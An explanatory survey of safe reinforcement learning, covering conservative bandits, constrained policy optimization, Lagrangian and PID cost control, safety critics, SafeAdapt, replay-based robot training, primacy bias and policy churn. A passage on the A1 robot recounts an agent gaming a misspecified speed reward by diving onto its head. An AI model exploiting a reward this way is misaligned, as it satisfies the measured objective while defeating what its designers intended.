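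*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In general, the agent's total expected reward must never fall below 1 − α times what the default action would have earned. Each use of the default, with average reward μ₀, adds αμ₀ to a budget for experiments. If α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, each use adds 0.05. Trying an action that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so the agent must use the default nine times for each such trial.

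Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts from a standard method that picks the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. Before taking that action, it computes a pessimistic estimate of the budget, and it takes the default if the estimate would fall below zero. Over n rounds with K alternatives, the standard method's regret is on the order of √(nKL), where L grows very slowly with n. The floor adds a term on the order of

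KL / (αμ₀).

Tightening the permitted loss from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the extra regret by ten. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But this extra regret hardly grows with time, and in simulations with α = 0.1 the cautious algorithm eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained one. The simpler plan of saving up the whole budget before experimenting multiplies the regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

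*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) sets the same kind of floor for a company whose existing strategy chooses a different action in each round. In the experiments of *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), the unconstrained method explored heavily at first and could fall far below the floor. The conservative methods did not fall below it, but they had higher regret.

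States make the problem harder because a seemingly harmless exploratory action may lead to one from which good performance is impossible. Returning to the old policy may not rebuild the budget, because the agent is no longer in the states that policy would have reached. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) handle this in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* with a set of environment models, all consistent with the data. The algorithm picks an exploratory policy using the most favourable model and checks it against the least favourable one. If the check fails, it runs the old policy instead.

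Over T steps, the regret is still on the order of √T, as without a floor. But the time the agent spends on the old policy can also grow with √T, whereas in bandits it stays nearly constant. On an inventory problem, the old policy earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. The unconstrained learner broke the floor in a considerable share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when the permitted loss was small. The conservative learner never broke it, but it began by following the old policy and took longer to learn.

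Two features of these results limit their use for safety. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so their results don't cover settings where an action can do permanent damage. The floor also applies to the running total, so an agent that has built up a surplus can have a very bad episode and still stay above the floor. That is acceptable for a website but not in a hospital, where good results for other patients don't make up for harm to one.

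### How many deployments learning requires

Each policy change may also require internal tests and approval, which can cost more than the data. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask how few deployments an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy if it can collect a large batch of episodes in each one. They study problems with H steps per episode, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features.

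If each deployed policy must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation, some problems require on the order of dH deployments. Random choices help, but even then some problems require on the order of

H / log_d(NH),

with N the number of episodes per deployment. For d = 10, H = 100 and a million episodes per deployment, and leaving out constant factors, the two bounds are 1,000 and 12.5. Collecting ten times as many episodes only lowers the second figure to about 11.

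More data helps so little because the agent has to learn in stages. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment with several phases. If the early phases work badly, patients drop out, and the hospital learns almost nothing about the later ones. It has to find a good early treatment and deploy it before it can study the later phases. A method that allows only small changes each time will need even more deployments.

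Huang and colleagues also give algorithms that match both bounds up to constant or logarithmic factors. The one that needs fewer deployments uses mixed policies, which randomly pick one of several deterministic policies at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. A company can use a mixed policy by assigning different users to different deterministic policies.

Mixing can also enforce a performance floor by reserving a share of episodes for exploration and using the proven policy for the rest. Suppose the proven policy earns an average reward of 0.8, the company will accept an average loss of 5%, and exploratory episodes may earn nothing. Exploration can then take up at most 5% of episodes, so collecting the same exploratory data takes 20 times as many episodes as exploring in every one. This need not require more deployments, but the users in that 5% bear all the risk.

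## Constrained policy optimization and limits on harm during training

A performance floor protects only the return, so it prevents only harm that the reward penalizes. In one simulated task from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a four-legged robot called the ant earns reward for running round a circle with a radius of 10, but only a strip extending 3 units to either side of the centre is safe. A robot that keeps to the circle spends about 80% of its time outside the strip, and TRPO, which optimizes only reward, learns behaviour that breaks the safety limit. Its return can rise at every update while the robot spends more time in the unsafe area.

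### A separate limit on cost

The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of the learning loop together form a Markov decision process. With one or more separate costs, each with its own limit d, it becomes a constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises return subject to

J_C(π) = expected total of γ^t·c_t ≤ d,

where c_t is the cost at step t. A policy that respects every limit is called feasible.

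The alternative is to subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward, but then the engineer has to guess how large the penalty should be. Achiam et al. (2017) tried this on the ant. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant earned high rewards but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

A limit on expected cost still permits some harm. In another of their tasks, a simple robot collects apples and must avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode on average. Each update used 50,000 interactions, or about 3,300 episodes of 15 steps, so an agent at the limit hits about 330 bombs per update. The constraint limits harm per episode, but total harm keeps growing as training continues.

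### One constrained update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds a cost limit to the TRPO update.

1. The agent collects a batch with its current policy. It estimates two advantages for every action, one for reward and one for cost. A positive cost advantage means that the action leads to more future cost than the policy's average action.
2. It predicts the return of a new policy as TRPO does, and predicts the cost as J_C(old) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ), where A_C is the cost advantage. Both predictions, known as surrogates, use the states that the old policy visited.
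3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ.
4. To make this search practical, it treats both predictions as straight lines near the old parameters. The best step then points along F⁻¹(g − νb), where g is the gradient of the return, b is the gradient of the cost and F is the Fisher matrix from TRPO. The number ν is a price on cost, which the agent calculates from scratch at every update.
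5. It shortens the step if the resulting policy fails the cost or KL limit on the recorded batch.

If every policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, ν is zero and the agent takes an ordinary TRPO step. Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets it, usually because an earlier estimate was wrong. Suppose the limit is 10 and one update can cut the predicted cost by at most 2. If the current cost is 11.5, the agent picks the best policy in the trust region that meets the limit. If the current cost is 13, no such policy exists, so the agent takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region permits, here to 11. The next update can normally meet the limit.

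### How loose the guarantee is

Even with perfect advantage estimates, the true cost can exceed the limit, because the new policy visits different states from the old one. Achiam and colleagues proved that

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign.

With a KL limit of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100. With a cost limit of 10, the bound therefore adds information only if ε is below about 0.064, so a single state where the new policy raises expected future cost by 0.1 makes it uninformative. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require ε to be below 0.0007. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the factor from 1,400 to about 5,600 but the largest possible cost only to 200. For a given ε, a KL limit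 a hundred times smaller reduces the possible excess only tenfold.

The paper also describes a stricter update that would never break the limit, provided the first policy satisfies it. This update adds a margin to the predicted cost to account for the change in policy. Like TRPO's theoretical penalty, the margin permits only tiny steps when γ is close to 1, so CPO leaves it out. The case for CPO at practical step sizes therefore depends on experiments.

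### CPO on simulated robots

Achiam and colleagues trained a point-like robot, the ant and a simple humanoid on the circle task, and also trained the point robot and the ant on the apple task. They ran five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others. CPO kept costs approximately at the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at the limit for the point robot. TRPO's best behaviour broke the limits.

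To help CPO meet these limits, four of the five experiments had the agent limit a padded cost, which was the true cost plus a network's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The main results show this padded cost. In a separate test on the true cost, the padding made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to the limit even without it. CPO also needed careful cost estimates, because one common way of estimating cost advantages exaggerated the cost gradient for the ant and the humanoid and led to unsafe steps.

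Like TRPO, CPO discards each batch after one update. The ant needed 100,000 new interactions every time.

### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods also put a price on cost, but they adjust it gradually instead of recalculating it. The agent maximises

return − λ·(cost − d),

and after each update it changes the price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, to

max(0, λ + α·(cost − d)).

The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. This is simple to add to almost any algorithm. If training succeeds, the final policy should meet the limit, but earlier policies may exceed it.

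Lagrangian methods often oscillate around the cost limit because the multiplier λ depends on past violations and so lags behind the policy. Suppose the limit is 50 and the cost changes by 10(1 − λ) per update, so it holds steady when λ is 1. The agent starts at a cost of 50, with λ = 0 and a multiplier step size of α = 0.01. Because λ starts too low, the cost climbs to 82 by the fifth update. When the cost returns to 50, around the tenth update, λ has reached 2, so the cost keeps falling, to 18. It rises again once λ drops below 1, and the cycle repeats about every 20 updates.

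Achiam and colleagues saw a similar failure in the ant, even though they gave the Lagrangian method the same trust region as CPO. The robot stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its constraint cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward in some cases.

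In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The standard rule responds only to the accumulated excess, while a PID controller also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. In the example above, adding 0.05 times the current excess to the Lagrange multiplier limits the peak to about 65, and the cost is within 1 of the limit after 14 updates. The derivative term raises the multiplier further while the cost is still climbing.

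Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that PID control quickly brought costs under control on simple tasks, but costs still oscillated on harder ones. They say the controller overcorrects because a neural network policy does not respond to the penalty weight in a fixed, proportional way, so controller settings that suit one stage of training can be wrong for another.

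Oscillation can also occur without a multiplier. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example with a single decision. Going left ends the task sooner, which earns more, but makes failure more likely. The agent must keep its probability of failure at or below 0.85. While its policy is to go right, it calculates that going left once would carry a risk of 0.82, so it switches to left. But it can return to the same state, and because it now goes left every time, its risk rises to 0.89. It then switches back to right, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

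The agent wrongly assumes that it will follow its old policy after the new action. CPO's cost surrogate relies on the same assumption, but the trust region limits the resulting error in each update. Lee and colleagues require a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, so their agent cannot make a small change.

### Comparisons on shared benchmarks

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with separate rewards and costs. They found that CPO, despite the theoretical advantage of constraining every update, met its cost limits on these harder tasks less reliably than Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO.

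Sun and colleagues used a successor to this benchmark to test their method, Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO). Within a trust region, FCPO maximises the predicted return minus σ times any predicted excess over the cost limit. This problem always has a solution, even when the current policy is far over the limit, so FCPO needs no separate recovery step. If σ is large enough, the best solution is the same as that of the constrained problem. In an idealised version, updates never increase the violation, and once the policy is within the limit, they improve its reward while keeping it there. This guarantee does not apply to the practical version, which uses PPO's clipping and stops updating on a batch when the KL divergence gets too large.

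Each method trained for 10 million interactions with a cost limit of 25. The table gives average reward and then average cost.

| Task | CPO | PID Lagrangian | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 87.0 / 15.0 | 86.6 / 46.9 | 96.2 / 13.7 |
| Car, circle | 37.3 / 64.7 | 35.6 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 16.1 |
| Point robot, goal | 20.0 / 26.5 | 9.4 / 28.6 | 21.3 / 29.8 |
| Car, goal | 22.5 / 30.3 | 12.2 / 24.6 | 24.0 / 31.4 |
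| Ant | 3,031 / 14.3 | 3,271 / 30.0 | 3,336 / 17.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,844 / 21.0 | 3,002 / 2.2 | 3,053 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 / 26.7 | 41.3 / 23.2 | 147.4 / 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 / 0.2 | 6,408 / 36.5 | 6,620 / 5.9 |

FCPO earned the most reward on all eight tasks and met the limit on six. On the two goal tasks, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than CPO did. CPO's figures for the car on the circle task are identical to another method's in the same paper, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

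Individual episodes could be much worse than these averages. FCPO's cost for the point robot on the circle task averaged 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23, so some episodes must have gone well over 25. The humanoid under PID control averaged 36.5 with a standard deviation of 50. The table also covers only one trained policy per method and task. Sun and colleagues tested these policies after training, with exploration switched off, so the harm during training could be quite different.

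### Counting failures while the agent learns

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) directly measured harm during training. The agent receives a signal only when it fails catastrophically, for example by falling over, rather than a graded cost. It uses these signals to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure.

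The critic is deliberately pessimistic. Its training pushes up the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and pushes down the risk of actions already in the data. Before acting, the agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is at most

(1 − γ)·(χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode. Otherwise it samples again. After 100 tries it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, even if that is above the threshold. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. If recent failures exceed χ, the threshold is negative, and the agent simply takes the least risky action it has sampled. The policy updates also include the estimated risk, as a Lagrangian constraint inside a trust region.

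Bharadhwaj and colleagues derived a bound on the probability of failure after each update. It contains the same large worst-case term as CPO's bound, minus an amount that grows with the critic's pessimism. At the settings they used, that amount is too small to make the guarantee meaningful. With a KL limit of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the critic would have to overestimate the risk by about 28 on average to cancel the worst-case term, but they cap its estimates at 1.

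The experiments are more encouraging. They covered five simulated tasks, including steering a car round traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. With χ = 0.03 and four seeds, the agent's failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than those of CPO and the other methods tested, and its rewards were similar or better. CPO eventually got close to zero failures as well, but it took longer and failed more often along the way. In the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already stand, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues considered the task too hard otherwise.

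### Keeping old safety while learning a new task

The methods described so far limit harm on the task the agent is learning. Retraining an agent that is already safe can also erase its safe behavior. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) guarantees, under strict conditions, that retraining preserves this behavior. It certifies a whole region of policies before retraining begins, so engineers don't have to test each update separately.

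1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The program lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
2. Starting from a policy that is safe in all these states, the program looks for the largest box of parameters in which every policy is safe. The box allows each parameter to move up or down by its own fixed amount.
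3. The agent trains on the new task with PPO. After each gradient step, the program moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

The certificate in the second step uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of parameter values through the network layer by layer to get lower and upper bounds on each action's score. The program then checks that the total probability of the safe actions always exceeds M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the total must exceed 0.75. At least one safe action then has a probability above 0.25, and the unsafe action has a probability below 0.25, so the most likely action is safe.

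Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained an agent on one map, moved the holes and trained it again. For comparison, they used PPO with no restraint and PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. The results after the second round of training were as follows.

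| Map and method | Hazardous states handled safely, old map | Safe episodes, old map | Goal reached, old map | Goal reached, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, PPO | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 8×8, PPO | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
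| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

The 94% and 60% for elastic weight consolidation on the small map show why a partial safeguard can be poor, because forgetting to avoid a single hole on the agent's path is enough to end an episode. The penalty only discourages changes, so a strong enough reward outweighs it. SafeAdapt's box is a hard limit, and on the larger map it seems to have kept some runs from learning the new task.

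In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt was again the only method that stayed safe in every hazardous state. The other methods' episodes were also all safe, because the agents did not reach the states where their policies had become unsafe.

The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall through the ice while it learns the new map. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action. PPO samples actions during training, and in the example above the certificate allows an unsafe action with a probability of almost 0.25. The program must be able to list every hazardous state, which rules out continuous positions and speeds, and somebody must know the correct labels in advance. Interval bounds also become looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the box, and the box may not contain a good policy for the new task.

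### Learning where the danger ends

An agent needs experience near a hazard to learn exactly where the hazard begins, and a strict limit prevents that experience. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that lowering the limit χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Failures continued even at χ = 0 because the critic was inaccurate early on, and an agent that learns about failure only from its own failures cannot avoid them all. Failures fell below the chosen thresholds only after about 500 episodes.

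Later in training, excessive caution can sustain itself. If the critic wrongly rejects a safe action, the agent does not try it and collects no evidence that it is safe. The critic's training makes this worse because it raises the estimated risk of actions that are missing from the data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a critic with greatly exaggerated estimates might reject every action, and the agent would stop. The limit of 100 tries prevents that, but it means the agent sometimes takes an action whose estimated risk is too high.

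Sun and colleagues report an extreme case with P3O, which penalises violations much as FCPO does but without FCPO's trust region. On the two goal tasks, P3O earned average rewards of 0.8 and −0.1, while FCPO earned 21.3 and 24.0. Sun and colleagues explain that P3O learned to stay away from the safety limit, and that the best rewards often lie close to it. Even so, P3O exceeded the limit of 25 on one of the two tasks, with an average cost of 27.9.

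Engineers can supply some of the missing knowledge. SafeAdapt uses their labels, and the safety critic can learn from logged data before the agent first acts. But labels work only where someone already knows the boundary between safe and unsafe, and logs help locate it only if they include failures caused by an earlier agent or person.

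## Atari agents and a walking robot that reuse old data

TRPO, PPO and CPO discard each batch of experience soon after collecting it, whereas off-policy methods store it and train on it repeatedly. Off-policy methods have produced strong Atari agents and taught a real four-legged robot to walk in two hours. Reusing experience saves data but makes training less stable, because most of the stored experience comes from policies that the agent no longer follows.

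### Learning from a store of experience

According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), the deep Q-network (DQN) was the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm to reach human-level performance on a broad set of tasks, the Atari games. Its network estimates Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. Over training, ε usually falls from 1 to a small value such as 0.05.

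The agent saves every step in a replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state s′. For each update it draws a random batch of records and moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

The target does not depend on why the agent took action a, so a record from an old policy is still a valid example of how the environment responds.

Each record can therefore be used many times. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained a DQN-type agent on 32 records after every four actions, so each record was used eight times on average. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, trained soft actor-critic, a later off-policy method, on 256 records after every action, or an average of 256 uses per record. PPO makes its ten or so passes right after collecting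 the data, while the policy is still close to the one that collected it.

Replay trains the network on states that old policies visited, so its estimates may be accurate in those states but poor in the ones the agent visits now. The same mismatch arises when engineers train a language model on answers from an older version of the model.

### When value estimates run away

DQN's target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn before an episode ends. Combining bootstrapping with function approximation and off-policy data, known as the deadly triad, can make the estimates grow without limit.

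A network with a single parameter w is enough to show this. It values state A at w and state B at 2w. The agent moves from A to B, then the episode ends. No step earns a reward, so both true values are zero. An update on the step from A moves w towards γ·2w. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.098. At the same learning rate, an update on the step from B moves 2w towards zero and multiplies w by 0.6.

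An agent that learns from its own episodes makes these updates equally often, and w shrinks to zero. Data from another policy may not have that balance, for instance if that policy usually took a different action at B. If the buffer holds six steps from A for every one from B that follows the agent's policy, w grows without limit. A hundred updates on the step from A alone multiply w by more than 11,000. This divergence requires all three parts of the triad. With actual returns as targets, A's value would move towards zero. With separate parameters for A and B, raising one value would not raise the other.

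A target network slows this growth. The agent computes its targets from an older copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally. In the example, w can then grow to at most about double its value between refreshes of the copy, no matter how many updates the agent makes. This leaves time for updates on other data to correct the error, but it doesn't remove the cause.

Paired critics, which are two networks that estimate Q, address a different error, the tendency of the maximum of several noisy estimates to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and a network estimates each at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate then averages +0.5. Bootstrapping passes this error back from state to state, and at γ = 0.99 it can add up to almost 50. If the agent uses the lower of the two critics' estimates for each action, the average error in the example falls from +0.5 to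 −0.125.

Neither remedy always works. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) show a simulated walker whose estimates exploded despite paired critics. They report that once estimates diverge like this, they do not recover even after hundreds of thousands of steps. In another run, about 2% of the stored episodes reached the goal, yet the agent learned nothing from them. They describe both patterns as frequent.

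### Rewarding randomness

Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses replay, target networks and paired critics, and it adds a bonus for entropy. The agent maximises the expected total of

r − α·log π(a|s),

where the average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy and α, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. For given value estimates, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). If two actions have values of 10 and 9, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 99.3% of the time at α = 0.2. It goes on trying the other action, which helps an agent whose estimates are still wrong. The bonus restrains how certain the policy becomes, but it does not limit how far one update moves the policy, as a trust region would.

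The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the better action's share at α = 1 would rise from 73% to 99.995%, and exploration would nearly stop. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) found in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one range of reward scales suited three standard simulated robots, but a simulation of the robot they wanted to train needed a scale about a hundred times larger. An engineer can search for the right setting in a simulator, but on a real robot each attempt takes hours and may damage the machine.

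Their solution was to set a minimum for the average entropy, H, and adjust the temperature automatically:

α ← α + λ·(H − current entropy),

with λ a small learning rate. The temperature rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is more random than necessary. This is the Lagrangian rule for cost limits from the previous section, applied to a minimum on randomness. Because the minimum applies to the average over states, the policy can be almost deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

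Haarnoja and colleagues set H to −1 for each dimension of the action. Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, and −1 corresponds to choosing uniformly from an interval about 0.37 wide. The same rule worked on four benchmark tasks and on the simulated robot. With a fixed temperature, entropy slowly fell as the value estimates grew, much as it does in language models trained to reason.

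### Two hours on a real robot

The robot was a Minitaur, a small four-legged machine with two motors per leg. Three programs ran at the same time. One ran the latest policy on the robot, one computed the reward from motion-capture measurements, and one trained the networks on data from the replay buffer. The robot earned reward for distance, minus penalties for jerky movement, tilting sideways and folding its front legs under its body.

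The robot learned to walk in about 160,000 control steps, spread over roughly 400 attempts of at most ten seconds each. Training took about two hours, but at 50 steps a second the robot was moving for only about 53 minutes of that. TRPO's simulated walker used 200 million interactions, 1,250 times as many, although the robots and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

With the finished gait, the robot walked at 0.32 metres per second, about as fast as with the manufacturer's controller. It had trained only on flat ground, but it handled a slope, steps and wooden blocks in all ten repeated tests. In simulation, the policy withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons, compared with 130 for the best of 1,000 PPO runs. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute this robustness to the entropy bonus, because random actions during training take the robot into more varied situations. This is plausible,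 but they did not train the real robot without the bonus, and PPO differs from SAC in many other ways.

The algorithm did not limit harm while the robot learned. When the robot fell, someone had to stand it back up. Haarnoja and colleagues protected the hardware by making the legs yield under force and by smoothing the robot's movements during the first 50 attempts. They name the lack of a safety layer and the need for manual resets as the two main obstacles to training larger robots this way.

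### Twenty minutes, with twenty updates per step

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a more complex robot, the A1, in about 20 minutes and fewer than 20,000 steps. All four runs on indoor foam tiles succeeded, as did training on a mattress, deep wood mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The A1 used an eighth as many steps as the Minitaur, but this overstates the time saved, because the A1 chose only 20 actions a second. It was in motion for about 17 minutes, roughly a third as long as the Minitaur.

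Most SAC agents update the critics once per step. Smith and colleagues updated them 20 times between one action and the next, while updating the policy once. So many updates on so few data encourage the critics to overestimate and to fit the current target network too closely. Smith and colleagues compared several remedies on a simulated A1, with ten random seeds each:

- With 20 updates per step and no remedy, SAC needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed.
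- A large group of critics, with each target taken from the lowest of a random few, saved about 5,000 steps.
- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during each update, did about as well as the group of critics.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard range, did better still.

They conclude that using some remedy matters more than which one is used. On the real robot they combined dropout with layer normalisation, which takes less computation than a large group of critics. The updates had to fit into the 0.05 seconds between actions. An optimised program made 2,400 critic updates per second on a laptop, while their best version using another software library was too slow.

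The robot's success also depended on design choices outside the algorithm. Smith and colleagues restricted each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose, and without this restriction the simulated robot made no progress. They also found that a different default pose caused fewer failures on the real machine. These choices made exploration safer and faster, but they ruled out any gait that needs larger movements.

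An early version of the reward measured the robot's speed in the direction it faced. The robot learned to dive onto its head, since a body tipping forward and falling moves quickly in that direction. A more stable update rule would not have helped, because diving did earn more reward. Smith and colleagues corrected the reward to measure speed along the ground.

### Early data and resets

Heavy reuse gives the earliest data a large influence because they stay in the buffer longest. Nikishin and colleagues call the harm this causes the primacy bias. In an extreme test, they let a SAC agent take 100 steps on a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on those data, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

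In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings but newly initialized networks, which quickly approached the best possible performance. This shows that the first agent had collected useful experience but could no longer learn from it.

They therefore reset the networks periodically but kept the buffer. For SAC on simulated robots, they replaced all the networks with random ones every 200,000 steps. For SPR, a data-efficient Atari agent, they replaced only the last layer. For DrQ, which controls simulated robots from images, they replaced the last three of seven layers. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores, using the best number of updates per step for each version.

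| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots from images | 569 | 762 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two agents. Resets helped more as reuse increased, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. Resets also worked where dropout and penalties on large weights did not. This seems at odds with the A1 results, but the A1 trained for only 20,000 steps, a tenth of the interval between SAC's resets, so damage that builds up slowly may not have had time to appear.

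Performance drops sharply after every reset. In simulation it usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the buffer still holds the agent's past experience. On the A1, a few thousand steps would take several minutes, during which the robot would be unable to walk. Resets improve the final result but make training less stable by the first section's measures of short-term risk and drawdown. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new networks on the buffer before they act, or switching to them gradually.

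*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* suggests that the primacy bias may be one case of a wider problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a repeating sequence of Atari games and found that they lost the ability to learn good policies. Only a tiny fraction of the neurons still produced any output. A different type of neuron reduced the problem, but the agents still could not make good use of what they had learned before.

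PPO agents in *No Representation, No Trust* had similar failures without a replay buffer, so replay is not the only cause. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity loss is widespread in on-policy training when the task changes. Several remedies from other settings failed there, and some did worse than no remedy.

### A tenth of all choices change after one update

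DQN has no trust region, and its policy changes quickly. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update typically changes the greedy action in about 10% of states, which they call policy churn. In an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median estimate was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates.

Schaul and colleagues measured how often greedy actions change by using the target network, which is exactly one update behind the main network just after the agent refreshes it. They compared the two networks' greedy actions on states from the replay buffer, across 15 Atari games with three seeds each. On average, each update changed about 9% of greedy actions for a DQN-type agent and 6% for R2D2, a very different agent with a larger network and a memory. Even after the score on Pong had stopped improving, each update changed about 5% of greedy actions. Over ten million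 updates, a DQN agent changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state.

For a greedy policy, the share of states where the action changes equals the average total variation between the old and new policies. TRPO limits the KL divergence to 0.01, which keeps the average total variation to at most about 0.07. A single DQN update based on 32 records therefore changes the greedy policy more than TRPO allows in an update based on tens of thousands of new interactions.

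The cause seems to be noisy updates to a network in which all states share parameters. Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues held the data fixed, and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It dropped dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. Small differences between action values also contribute, because a slight error can then change which action ranks highest.

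Performance can hold up through so much change because many of the switches have little effect on the return. They can still affect safety, because two actions with the same reward can differ in how much harm they do.

### Churn as exploration

Schaul and colleagues argue that the constant changes help the agent explore. Their evidence comes from four versions of the DQN-type agent:

- The standard agent, with ε = 0.01, explored through both random actions and churn.
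- With ε = 0 after the first 2% of training, churn was the only source of exploration left. The agent still performed well in many games.
- With ε = 0.01 but actions chosen by the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames, the agent's behaviour had much less churn. Performance fell in some games.
- With ε = 0 and actions chosen by the target network, performance often collapsed completely.

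The collapse in the last version is good evidence that churn can replace deliberate random actions, though each setting had only three seeds. Acting with the target network also delays the use of new knowledge, but Schaul and colleagues argue that a delay of 120,000 frames is too short to matter. They expect churn to explore more consistently than ε-greedy, in which the next greedy action often undoes a random one. Churn should also favour actions with nearly the highest value, which helps when other actions are deadly.

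### The case for less churn

Tang and Berseth reached a less favourable view. An update changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch, and these unplanned changes distort the targets for the next update, which then causes further unplanned changes. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch and penalises changes to the outputs on it. For value estimates, the penalty is the average of

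( Q_current(s,a) − Q_previous(s,a) )²

over that batch. On simplified Atari games, with six seeds, CHAIN reduced churn and raised both the speed of learning and the final scores of a DQN-type agent.

CHAIN also improved PPO, which clipping does not protect from churn, in most of Tang and Berseth's tests. With networks four times as wide as usual and six seeds, it raised PPO's average return after 10 million interactions from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated ant, from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid and from 3,795 to 4,668 on a walker. But the best penalty strength varied between tasks, and Tang and Berseth acknowledge that they do not fully understand which effects of churn are useful.

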